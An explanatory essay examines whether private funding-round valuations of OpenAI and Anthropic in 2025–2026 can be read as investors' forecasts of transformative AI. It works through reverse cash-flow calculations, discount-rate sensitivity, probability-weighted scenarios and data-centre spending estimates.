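# What private market valuations of AI labs imply about expected capabilities and timelines

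## How AI labs are priced, and when a price could count as a forecast

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Both have raised large sums by selling shares privately to investment funds, state-owned funds and big technology companies, and each sale puts a price on the whole company. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to about $1.25 trillion in November 2026. Anthropic's rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, and the company has since filed to go public.

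One possible reason investors value a lab at about a trillion dollars is that they expect transformative AI soon. Transformative AI means AI that changes living standards on a very large scale, for example by multiplying the rate of economic growth, or that threatens human survival. A timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive, best given as probabilities over dates.

A high valuation does not by itself show that investors expect AI to transform the economy. Apple's market value passed a trillion dollars in 2018 largely because of phone sales, and few people took its share price as a forecast of an economic revolution. Whether an AI lab's valuation is more informative depends on how the price is set and what buyers of the shares get.

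### How a funding round sets a price

A private company raises money in a funding round by selling newly created shares to investors. It first negotiates with one or more lead investors over what the company is worth before the new money comes in, which is called the pre-money valuation. Dividing this by the fully diluted share count (all existing shares plus any promised to staff, including through options) gives the price per share. Multiplying that price by all the shares, including the new ones, gives the post-money valuation, which is usually the headline number.

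Suppose a company has 90 million shares, and its founders and lead investor agree on a valuation of $900 million, or $10 a share. Investors then put in $100 million for 10 million new shares, which gives them a tenth of the company. The post-money valuation is $1 billion because there are now 100 million shares at $10 each, although the new investors paid only $100 million.

The labs' valuations work the same way. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) breaks OpenAI's $852 billion headline valuation of March 2026 into a $730 billion pre-money valuation and $122 billion of new money. Investors who bought about 14% of the company therefore set the price for all of it. In OpenAI's November 2026 round, investors bought less than 2% of the company.

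A lab and its investors negotiate its valuation, and their starting figures can be far apart. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported in mid-September that investors were offering $1.2 trillion while OpenAI valued itself at $1.5 trillion. By the end of that month, the figure under discussion was about $1.4 trillion before new money, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). The round went ahead at a reported $1.25 trillion, much closer to the investors' offer. The initial $300 billion gap suggests that the facts only loosely determine the price.

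New investors usually get preferred shares, which carry extra rights, such as being repaid first if the company is sold or wound up. Founders and staff usually hold common shares, which lack those rights. The headline valuation applies the preferred price to every share, so it can overstate what the company is worth.

A buyer hopes to receive part of the company's future free cash flow, the money left from revenue after operating costs, taxes and investment. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand, sets how much less. At a discount rate of 15%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $25 now. In their funding announcements, the labs report revenue instead of free cash flow. They usually give it as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as one month's revenue times twelve.

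### Six prices and the sales behind them

The companies announced five of the six prices in the table below. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) gives the first, $300 billion, but does not mention sales. TheWrap's *OpenAI Valued at $300 Billion After Record-Setting Funding Round* adds that the company expected its 2025 sales to triple to $12.7 billion. Announcing its September round, Anthropic (2025) reported a revenue run rate above $5 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of that year. By February 2026 its run rate was $14 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and GIC (2026), a lead investor in that month's round, confirmed the $380 billion price. In spring 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, and Anthropic (2026) reported that its run rate had passed $47 billion earlier in May.

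The sixth price rests on press reports. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited unnamed sources who said that investors had wired $11 billion on 6 November and that up to $9 billion more could follow. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion. The closest OpenAI has come to confirming the price is a remark by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported by EconoTimes, that it was almost one and a half times March's. That fits the press reports, since $1.25 trillion is 1.47 times March's $852 billion.

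| Date | Lab | Price | Money raised | Reported sales | Price ÷ yearly sales | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | OpenAI | $300bn | $40bn | $1bn a quarter at end of 2024; $12.7bn expected for 2025 | 75 on the past pace, 24 on the forecast | Announced by OpenAI |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | $183bn | $13bn | Run rate above $5bn | Under 37 | Announced by Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $380bn | $30bn | Run rate $14bn | 27 | Announced by Anthropic |
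| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | $852bn | $122bn committed | $2bn a month | 36 | Announced by OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965bn | $65bn | Run rate above $47bn | Under 21 | Announced by Anthropic |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25tn | $15bn by 12 November | Annualised $50bn | 25 | Press reports, including Deutscher |

"Committed" money is what investors have promised, and some of OpenAI's $122 billion is conditional. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Anthropic's $65 billion includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed.

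The sales column is worse, because the labs count sales differently. When customers buy a lab's models through a partner's cloud service, a gross figure counts everything they pay, and a net figure leaves out the partner's share. In August 2026 the press put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $68 billion, but in October it emerged that the company was giving prospective investors a figure of about $50 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that the larger number included partners' gross revenue, to allow a more direct comparison with Anthropic's reported numbers, and that the smaller one was net. OpenAI's November price is 25 times sales on the net figure, which looks expensive beside Anthropic's 21 times in May, but about 18 times on the gross figure, which looks cheap. The prices are also from different months, so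 neither comparison deserves much weight.

A run rate also reflects sales at only one point in time. OpenAI took in $10 billion during the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion annualized, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The $50 billion run rate is higher because sales were climbing steeply and it reflects the end of the quarter. Wheatley reports that OpenAI told investors its run rate had grown 77% over those three months. Extrapolating that growth would have greatly overestimated the run rate at the end of November, which The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts at $50 billion, roughly where it stood two months before.

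Investors can also agree to a price before the company announces it. Peterson notes that on 27 February the Japanese group SoftBank signed up to invest $30 billion in OpenAI at the $730 billion pre-money valuation, more than a month before OpenAI announced the finished round. A month's delay can matter a good deal because a lab's revenue can grow quickly. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between its February and May announcements.

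Even with those caveats, the table fairly reliably shows that prices rose more slowly than sales. Anthropic's price grew a little over fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while its run rate grew roughly ninefold. A buyer in September paid up to $37 for each dollar of yearly sales, and a buyer in May paid about $21. So the climb towards a trillion dollars could have happened without investors shortening their timelines over those months. They may still have shortened them, since sales growing this fast are evidence of what AI can do, and the ratio of price to sales normally falls as a company gets bigger and has less growth ahead of it.

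### What a price might be a forecast of

Someone who calls a $965 billion valuation a forecast could mean a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, or who will earn the money. A share entitles its owner to part of one company's profits, so its price bears directly on earnings and only by inference on capabilities and dates. That inference can be wrong in either direction.

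AI could be transformative while the labs earn little from it. Peterson, drawing on work by the economist David Teece, points out that firms that control factories or distribution networks may take the profits from a technology that somebody else developed. If a lab's model helps discover a successful drug, the lab might earn royalties and a stake in the product, or only the fee for running the model, with the drug company keeping the rest. Competition among labs could also pass the gains on to customers as low prices.

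An AI lab could also make money without AI transforming the economy. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, its coding tool, Claude Code, had a revenue run rate above $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. An investor could have bought in because they expected that product to spread through offices as earlier business software did, without having any opinion on whether AI would multiply economic growth.

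Timing is the hardest thing to infer from a share price. A share has no expiry date, so the buyer pays one price for a claim on all the company's future earnings, whether they come in 2028 or 2045.

### From a price back to a belief

People usually justify treating a price as a forecast by citing the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information. The economist Eugene Fama set it out in its modern form in 1970. If traders could tell from that information that a share was too cheap, they would buy it until it no longer was, and if it was too expensive, they would sell. On this view, a price combines the judgement of everyone with money at stake, and an outsider who disagrees with it should consider what the traders know.

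Fama also recognized a difficulty, which economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. Checking whether a price reflects the available information requires a model of what the price should be given that information. When the price and the model disagree, either the market has ignored something or the model is wrong, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which. The same problem arises when inferring investors' beliefs from a price, because the inference depends on a model of how beliefs become prices.

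The probability inferred from a lab's price depends on the payoffs the analyst assumes. Suppose a lab will be worth $5 trillion if it builds transformative AI and keeps a good part of the proceeds, and $500 billion otherwise. Ignoring discounting, a price of $1 trillion then implies a probability of about 11% for the first outcome. If that outcome is worth $3 trillion instead, the same price implies 20%.

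Peterson's paper takes the announced prices as given and calculates how much revenue would support them under stated assumptions. It leaves open whether investors judged the companies correctly and what they expected. Peterson notes that the paper cannot establish, for example, their expectations about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could speed up their own development.

### When a price would deserve to be called a forecast

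A price is most informative, and the model connecting it to beliefs is simplest, when buyers are well informed, people who disagree can bet against them, and everyone knows the discount rate and what the asset will pay in each circumstance. Lab shares meet these conditions very unevenly.

Investors in private rounds are fairly well informed. They see figures that the public does not. OpenAI's prospective investors heard that net revenue was about $50 billion while newspapers were still using a figure of $68 billion. The buyers include large professional funds with the resources to study the numbers. But they learn mostly about sales, costs and contracts, which helps little in predicting whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2045. On that question, they may know little more than an attentive outsider. Some buyers also sell chips or computing to the labs, so they have reasons to invest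 beyond the return on the shares.

Betting against a lab is close to impossible. With a listed company, a sceptic can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Short selling pushes the price down towards what sceptics think the company is worth. In a funding round there are no shares to borrow, so an investor who thinks $1.25 trillion is absurd stays away, and the remaining investors set the price. With less than 2% of OpenAI on offer in November 2026, the company needed only a few willing buyers to set its price.

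Sceptics can short the listed companies that depend on the labs, whose shares do react to news. When the lower OpenAI revenue figure came out on 8 October 2026, Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5% in a day, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 8%, according to Wheatley. But shorting these companies is an imprecise way to bet against the labs, because both have other customers and other problems, and a fall in their shares does not directly change the price in a private round.

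A share differs most from a real forecast in its payoff. On a prediction market, where people trade on future events, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders think the chance is somewhere near 30%, because the contract specifies the event, the date and the payment. A share in a lab specifies none of these. The $35 billion that Amazon made conditional comes closer, since some of that money depends on a technological milestone, but a stock-market listing would also trigger the payment.

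If transformative AI includes AI that threatens human survival, expecting it could lower a lab's price, because a share pays nothing if humans go extinct. A buyer who sees a 10% chance of extinction would offer about 10% less, as would a buyer who sees a 10% chance that the lab goes bankrupt. A lower price could therefore reflect either concern about extinction or doubts about the company's management.

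Even if the payoff were known, the discount rate would still be uncertain. A buyer who pays $25 today for money due in ten years expects about $100 at a discount rate of 15%, but only about $65 at 10%. Both rates are reasonable for a risky company. Analysts can estimate the rate for a listed share from years of daily movements against the rest of the market, but Anthropic's announcements between September 2025 and May 2026 give only three prices.

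## The revenue that the prices require

The discount rate and future profits behind a lab's price cannot be observed, but an analyst can assume a discount rate and solve for the profits. Peterson did this reverse cash-flow calculation in October 2026 for OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson estimated that OpenAI would need about $1.3 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years to justify its price, or about $350 billion on more generous assumptions. For comparison, Walmart's sales were about $680 billion in the year to January 2025.

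### The calculation, step by step

Peterson supposes that a lab's revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years while its cash margin, the share of revenue that ends up as free cash flow, improves steadily. After that, cash flow grows slowly for ever. The value today of all that cash has to equal the price:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m_t R_t}{(1+r)^t} \;+\; \frac{q}{(1+r)^T}\cdot\frac{(1+g)\,m_T R_T}{r-g} \;=\; \lambda P$$

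- *P* is the post-money valuation, and *λ* is the fraction of it that the business has to justify. Peterson uses 1, then tries 0.75, because a headline price can overstate what the business is worth.
- *R_t* is revenue in year *t*. It starts from *R₀*, the yearly pace of sales at the outset, and grows by the same percentage each year until it reaches *R_T* in the last year, *T*. *R_T* is the unknown.
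- *m_t* is the cash margin in year *t*, which moves in a straight line from *m₀* to *m_T*.
- *r* is the discount rate, and *g* is the yearly growth of cash flow after year *T*.
- *q* scales the value of everything after year *T*. At 1 it counts in full, at 0.5 by half.

For OpenAI, *P* is $852 billion and *R₀* is $24 billion, twelve times the $2 billion a month that the company reported in March 2026. Peterson takes *r* as 15%, *g* as 2%, and *λ* and *q* as 1, and lets the cash margin climb from -10% to 25%. The two sides balance when revenue reaches $1.321 trillion in year ten, which means growth of 49% every year for a decade. Working the formula through year by year gives this path:

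| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36bn | -6.5% | -$2bn | -$2bn |
| 3 | $80bn | 0.5% | $0.4bn | $0.3bn |
| 5 | $178bn | 7.5% | $13bn | $7bn |
| 8 | $593bn | 18% | $107bn | $35bn |
| 10 | $1,321bn | 25% | $330bn | $82bn |
| All years after 10 | grows 2% a year | 25% | grows 2% a year | $640bn |

The first ten years, including those the table skips, are worth $211 billion today. The remaining $640 billion, three quarters of the price, comes from later years. By year ten the business generates $330 billion of cash a year, and an investor who wants a 15% annual return and expects 2% growth would then pay about $2.6 trillion for it, which is worth $640 billion today. So a buyer at $852 billion is mostly paying for a huge and very profitable company in the late 2030s and beyond, with margins that competition has not worn away.

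Anthropic's price requires revenue of $1.469 trillion in year ten, which means growing 41% a year from a starting run rate of $47 billion. The years after the tenth account for 74% of the value. The revenue figures are nominal, so inflation accounts for part of the growth. At 2.5% inflation, $1.32 trillion in 2036 would buy what about $1.03 trillion buys now.

### Which assumptions matter

| What Peterson changes | OpenAI, year ten | Anthropic, year ten |
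|---|---|---|
| Nothing (15% discount rate, 25% final margin) | $1.32tn | $1.47tn |
| Discount rate of 10% | $0.57tn | $0.64tn |
| Final margin of 40% | $0.80tn | $0.88tn |
| Both of these | $0.35tn | $0.39tn |
| Half the value after year ten (*q* = 0.5) | $2.17tn | $2.39tn |
| Losses for five years, no cash flow in the sixth | $1.44tn | $1.63tn |
| Business worth three quarters of the price (*λ* = 0.75) | $0.98tn | $1.09tn |

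The required revenue depends heavily on the discount rate because so much of the value lies far in the future. Cutting the rate from 15% to 10% more than halves the required revenue. A dollar due in year ten is then worth 39 cents today instead of 25, and an investor who wants a 10% return will pay 12.5 times the next year's cash flow for the business in year ten, compared with 7.7 times for one who wants 15%. Lower expectations for the years after the tenth have about as large an effect in the other direction. If competition or a new technology halves the value of those years, OpenAI needs $2.17 trillion in revenue.

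Doubling starting sales lowers the strict requirement by only 2–3%, because ten years of growth matters far more than the starting point. The dispute over how to count OpenAI's sales therefore has almost no effect on the requirement.

A method that can value the same company at $347 billion or $2.2 trillion is open to the objection that its results just reflect the analyst's assumptions. In *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to discounted cash-flow methods in general. They argue that an analyst who combines every uncertainty into one growth rate and one discount rate hides the reasoning, so two analysts who disagree cannot find out why. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Peterson, who lists the assumptions and varies them openly.

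Kurz and colleagues also object, and this is harder to answer, that a single projected path gives no value to managers' freedom to delay, expand or abandon a project as they learn more. A lab can stop building if it finds little demand in 2029, or build faster if it finds plenty, so its shares should be worth somewhat more than the path implies, and the required revenue is somewhat too high. It is less clear how much of this freedom the labs have. According to press reports that Peterson cites, Anthropic has infrastructure obligations of $518 billion or more over about a decade and must pay about 80% of that whether or not it needs the capacity.

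A single revenue path can also mislead about what investors believe. Under the strict assumptions, an investor who gives OpenAI a one-in-four chance of reaching about $5.5 trillion of revenue, and expects nothing otherwise, would also pay $852 billion, despite thinking the company will probably fail.

The required revenue is still large under other inputs. At a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, OpenAI must sell $347 billion a year, fourteen times its starting pace and more than the $282 billion that Microsoft took in from all its products in the year to June 2025. A 40% margin is also optimistic. Peterson's benchmarks are ServiceNow, which sells software subscriptions and turned 34.5% of its revenue into cash in fiscal 2025, and the consultancy Accenture, which managed 15.6%. Subtracting the cost of paying staff in shares lowers those figures to 19.7% and 12.6%. At a 15% margin, close to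 Accenture's, and a 15% discount rate, the two labs would need combined revenue of $4.85 trillion. The strict 25% margin lies between the two benchmarks and seems the better guess, but a 15% discount rate is arguably too high for a company that will be large and established for most of the period that counts, so a fair reading is somewhere between the two extremes.

### At the prices of late 2026

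Peterson also calculated the revenue required by higher prices under discussion in the autumn. At $1.43 trillion, OpenAI would need $2.25 trillion of revenue in year ten on the strict assumptions (15% discount rate, 25% margin) or $593 billion on the generous ones (10% and 40%). At $2 trillion, Anthropic would need $3.12 trillion or $820 billion under the same two sets of assumptions.

OpenAI's latest round values it at $1.25 trillion, though the company was still trying to close the round on 2 December, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Interpolating between Peterson's results gives a required revenue at that valuation of about $1.96 trillion on the strict assumptions and $0.52 trillion on the generous ones. Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026), for which the same interpolation gives $2.3 trillion and $0.6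 trillion. Together the two companies would need about $4.3 trillion in revenue on the strict assumptions or $1.1 trillion on the generous ones.

Those requirements can change quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported in early November that sentiment had cooled over the previous month, and that some investors now valued Anthropic's planned listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from the roughly $2 trillion they had once expected. On the strict assumptions, that drop cut the implied yearly revenue for 2036 by about $800 billion, even though AI models did not get worse that month.

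### How the labs are doing against the path

OpenAI expects much higher revenue than in Peterson's path, but much lower cash flow. The path has revenue of $36 billion in the first year and $54 billion in the second. Dina reports that OpenAI forecasts about $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027. Peterson cites a Financial Times report that the company projected $350 billion for 2030, about twice the path's figure for year five.

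Forecasts that a company shows investors while raising money deserve some suspicion, and OpenAI's recent sales add to it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the quarter's performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. To take in $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to average $8.75 billion a month, about double its pace in November 2026. Peterson estimates that the company's planned data centres would support about $100 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2028 if each unit of computing capacity earned what it did in 2025. Reaching $105 billion in 2027 would therefore also require each unit to earn a good deal more, or capacity to arrive sooner.

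OpenAI's expected cash flow is worse than in Peterson's path, where the company loses $2 billion in the first year and generates a net $15 billion over the first five. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. In July, OpenAI had projected a total deficit of $278 billion for 2026–2030. When Peterson put that deficit into the formula, spread evenly over the first five years, OpenAI's required revenue rose from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion on the strict assumptions, or from $347 billion to $443 billion on the generous ones. If the whole deficit falls in the first year, the strict figure is $1.72 trillion, so heavier early spending makes the price harder to justify.

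OpenAI was still far from profitable in the third quarter. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites documents seen by The Wall Street Journal that show an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. The adjusted margin improved from -150% to -109% over the quarter, but the loss grew from $10.1 billion. Including pay in shares, the operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

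Anthropic is much closer to its path. In 2025 it lost more than $8 billion from operations on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss $567 million, with an adjusted operating margin of 15%. That quarter annualises to $68 billion, more than the $66 billion the path requires in year one. According to press reports that Peterson cites, investors have heard a forecast of $190–200 billion for 2028, when the path requires between $94 billion and $132 billion. However, Anthropic reports revenue gross and OpenAI reports it net, which makes Anthropic's look higher by comparison, and an adjusted operating margin leaves out costs that a cash margin includes. Anthropic's quarterly growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% is about what the path requires in a year.

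### What AI would have to do to earn it

Peterson compares the combined requirement at the spring prices, $2.79 trillion or $733 billion, with three guesses at what the world's businesses and consumers might spend on AI software and services in 2036:

| World spending on AI software and services in 2036 | Share the two labs need, strict assumptions | Share they need, generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
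| $2tn | 140% | 37% |
| $5tn | 56% | 15% |
| $10tn | 28% | 7% |

The research firm Gartner forecasts about $1.04 trillion of such spending in 2026, though Peterson warns that its categories differ and that its total may include sales between businesses. Reaching $5 trillion from that base would require growth of about 17% a year, and reaching $10 trillion about 25%. On the generous assumptions, the labs could earn the revenue their prices require with 15% of a market that grows at a fast but ordinary pace for a young technology. On the strict assumptions, they would need more than half of it, with Google, Microsoft, the Chinese labs and the consultancies that install AI sharing the rest.

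Subscriptions alone will not bring in the required revenue. Suppose OpenAI had 200 million paying consumers and 100 million paying office workers, compared with 50 million and 9 million in February 2026. Peterson estimates that they would pay $52.8 billion a year at list prices. The rest, $1.27 trillion on the strict assumptions or $295 billion on the generous ones, would have to come from customers who pay by usage, mostly businesses whose software calls OpenAI's models.

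In a paper on AI investment, the economist Jessica Wachter and the investor Jonathan Wachter value an average cognitive worker's output at $175,000 a year. At that rate, $2.79 trillion is the output of 16 million such workers, and $733 billion is the output of about 4 million. But customers will not pay the labs the full value of the work. For the labs to earn $2.79 trillion, AI has to do the work of 48 million people if they collect a third of that value, or 160 million, about the number of people employed in the United States, if they collect a tenth.

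The second possibility is plausible because AI prices have been falling fast. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud company that routes developers' requests to many AI models. The volume of text that OpenAI's models handled there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at published prices rose only about 15%. A lab in a price war has to automate far more work to earn the same revenue.

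Whether this revenue requires transformative AI depends on how much of the value the labs collect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts US output at about $31.5 trillion in 2026, and world output is roughly four times that. If the labs collect a third of the value, the work behind $2.79 trillion of revenue is worth $8.4 trillion, or about 7% of world output today. Over ten years, that would add perhaps 0.6 percentage points a year to world growth of around 3%, assuming that the people whose work AI takes over find equally productive jobs. AI would then be among the most successful products ever sold, but it would not multiply the rate of economic growth. If the labs collect a tenth, the work is worth about $28 trillion and adds about 2 points a year, which comes much closer to multiplying growth. Under the generous assumptions, the gains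 need to be only about a quarter as large.

The prices of spring 2026 are therefore compatible with AI that takes over a good part of routine office work and goes no further. They imply something transformative only if one also believes that the strict assumptions are right and that the labs will keep a small share of the value they create. Investors might well believe both, but the prices are not evidence that they do.

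Company executives expect even less than this. The Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, reported that American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.25% on average over three years and to reduce headcount by 1.2%. A 2.25% gain across the US economy is worth about $700 billion a year, and the same gain worldwide would be worth about $2.8 trillion. The two labs would have to collect all of the worldwide gain to meet the strict requirement, or about a quarter of it to meet the generous one. The executives were looking three years ahead and the labs have ten years to meet the requirement, so the forecasts need not conflict. But investors who accept the strict assumptions are counting on a much larger effect than the executives who buy AI currently expect.

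### Inferring expectations from spending on data centres

Economists have tried to infer beliefs about AI from companies' spending as well as from share prices. Wachter and Wachter start from what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spend on equipment and buildings. This was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to be $755 billion in 2026 and estimated at $1.09 trillion in 2027. They reason that managers would not spend this much unless they expected it at least to pay for itself.

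Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion the five firms spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, so the firms then had $620 billion of equipment. Between 2024 and 2027 they will spend $2.45 trillion. If that covers one year's wear on the old stock, the growth to a new stock, and three years' wear on the new one, the new stock is about $1.67 trillion, 2.7 times the old. In their model, the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to the productivity of the AI sector, so the managers must believe that this productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

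On its own, this jump adds about 5% to US output by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. Wachter and Wachter also give much larger figures for a scenario with a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. One more jump brings the addition to 20%, and two bring it to 58%. The investment data support the 5% estimate but not the 50% chance, which they chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, citing the wide spread of existing forecasts.

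For the years after 2030, the paper does use share prices. In May 2026 the dividends of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, came to 1.06% of its price. If investors want a return of about 8% a year after inflation, with about 1% coming from dividends, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute that growth to further AI jumps, and find that a 4% chance of a jump each year would produce it, which is about a one in three chance of at least one over a decade. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it treats the growth of the whole index as growth of the AI sector and leaves out the cash that companies return by buying back their own shares. The 7% is therefore probably too high.

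The calculation also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Brightman (2026), of the investment manager Research Affiliates, argues that more than half of the big technology companies' projected 2026 spending replaces obsolete hardware. If half of the new equipment wears out each year, compared with a quarter of the old stock, the Wachters' formula gives a jump of 1.9 instead of 2.7, because much of the spending would replace old equipment rather than add capacity.

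A related method estimates the revenue that data centres must bring in. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) requires each year's AI revenue to cover the yearly cost of wear, the running costs, and a return on the money invested. William Gildea and Azeem Azhar, whose estimate Edward Conard (2026) summarises, worked this out for a high-investment case with $3.5 trillion of AI equipment in service by 2030. A 15% return on that comes to $525 billion a year, and adding wear and running costs brings the total to about $1.3 trillion, 7.4 times current revenue. The companies that use the data centres to sell AI services would need $1.9–2.6 trillion in revenue. That is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic earn in 2036 in Peterson's strict case, but the data-centre owners need the whole industry to earn it by 2030.

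Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method infers what managers believe, and that managers may be as wrong as those who laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They add that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, each firm may invest as if it will win, so that together the firms build too much. Wachter and Wachter write that the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the productivity gains do not arrive.

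High share prices may be part of the reason for the spending, so the two may not be independent signs that investors expect something very large. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which optimistic valuations cause an expansion of AI equipment that investors would not otherwise have paid for, and some of that expansion lasts even after the valuations fall. If that is happening, companies would build the data centres whether or not the optimism was justified.

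## Why one price fits many timelines

Peterson's calculation follows a lab along a single path of revenue. Most investors have several futures in mind, and what they will pay is an average of what the shares would be worth in each, weighted by how likely they think each one is. With only two futures, one with transformative AI and one in which the lab stays an ordinary software company, the price is

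$$V = p \times V_T + (1-p) \times V_O$$

Here *p* is the probability of transformative AI, *V_T* is what the company would be worth today if investors knew that it was coming, and *V_O* is what the company would be worth if they knew that it wasn't. Only *V* is public. These combinations all give OpenAI's November price of $1.25 trillion:

| Chance of transformative AI | OpenAI's value if it comes | OpenAI's value if it doesn't |
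|---|---|---|
| 0% | anything | $1.25tn |
| 1% | $100tn | $0.25tn |
| 5% | $15tn | $0.53tn |
| 20% | $5tn | $0.31tn |
| 50% | $1tn | $1.5tn |

An investor with the beliefs in the top row just thinks OpenAI will be a very good software company. An investor in the 1% row thinks it is probably overpriced as a software company, but wants the small chance that it will be worth nearly as much as a year of world output. An investor in the bottom row thinks transformative AI is as likely as not and would be bad for OpenAI, so news that it was closer would lower the price.

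How much of OpenAI's price could be a bet on transformative AI depends on the value of its ordinary business. If OpenAI reaches $500 billion in annual sales by 2036 without transformative AI, Peterson's formula values it at about $0.33 trillion on the strict assumptions and about $1.2 trillion on the generous ones. The ordinary business would then explain less than half of the price under the strict assumptions and almost all of it under the generous ones.

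### Adding dates

A timeline also needs dates, but a share price reflects both when transformative AI might arrive and how likely it is to arrive at all. Suppose OpenAI will be worth $20 trillion on the day transformative AI arrives, and nothing if it never does. The table shows what that $20 trillion is worth today at two discount rates, and what probability of arrival would justify paying $1.25 trillion.

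| Arrival | Worth today at 15% | Chance needed | Worth today at 10% | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $9.9tn | about 12.5% | $12.4tn | 10% |
| In 10 years | $4.9tn | 25% | $7.7tn | 16% |
| In 20 years | $1.2tn | about 100% | $3.0tn | 42% |

At a 15% discount rate, an investor who sees a one-in-eight chance that transformative AI arrives in 2031 would pay about the same as an investor who is certain it will arrive in 2046. If OpenAI's ordinary business is worth $1 trillion either way and the $20 trillion is additional, the chances needed at 15% fall to 2.5%, 5% and 20%.

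Real timelines spread the probability over many years. If transformative AI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, the prize is worth $20 trillion × *h* / (*h* + *r*) today, where *r* is the discount rate. With *h* at 1% and *r* at 15%, this is $1.25 trillion. At that rate, the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years is about 10%, and it doesn't pass 50% for 69 years. Few people would call that a short timeline, yet it supports the same price as a one-in-eight chance of arrival in 2031.

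Changes in the price are also hard to interpret. If OpenAI's whole price is a bet that it will be worth $20 trillion in ten years, the rise between March and November could mean that investors raised their estimate of the chance from 17% to 25%. They could also have kept that estimate at 25% and moved the expected date closer by a little under three years, or raised their estimate of what ChatGPT and the coding tools will earn.

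### When transformative AI does not pay shareholders

The $20 trillion prize assumes that OpenAI's shareholders collect if transformative AI arrives, but they might not. Someone who is 80% sure that transformative AI will arrive in ten years, but gives OpenAI only a one-in-three chance of being the lab that profits, would pay about $1.3 trillion at a 15% discount rate. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI at 25% and is sure that OpenAI would profit would pay almost the same. The price alone therefore doesn't show which of these views investors hold.

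A lab's share price also reflects the chance that another lab will win. On 4 December 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had stalled, the computing firm CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Oracle fell 9.5%, but Anthropic rose 4.1%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. One analyst quoted by Kiplinger thought that demand was shifting between labs rather than collapsing. If so, a lab's share price depends partly on how badly its rivals are doing. An investor could avoid picking a winner by owning every lab, but if the labs compete hard enough, most of the gains will go to their customers through low prices.

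Suppliers could also take the profits. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs use, was worth $3.30 trillion even during a steep fall on 4 December, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026). That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Deutscher notes a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. OpenAI has to pay its suppliers before shareholders get anything.

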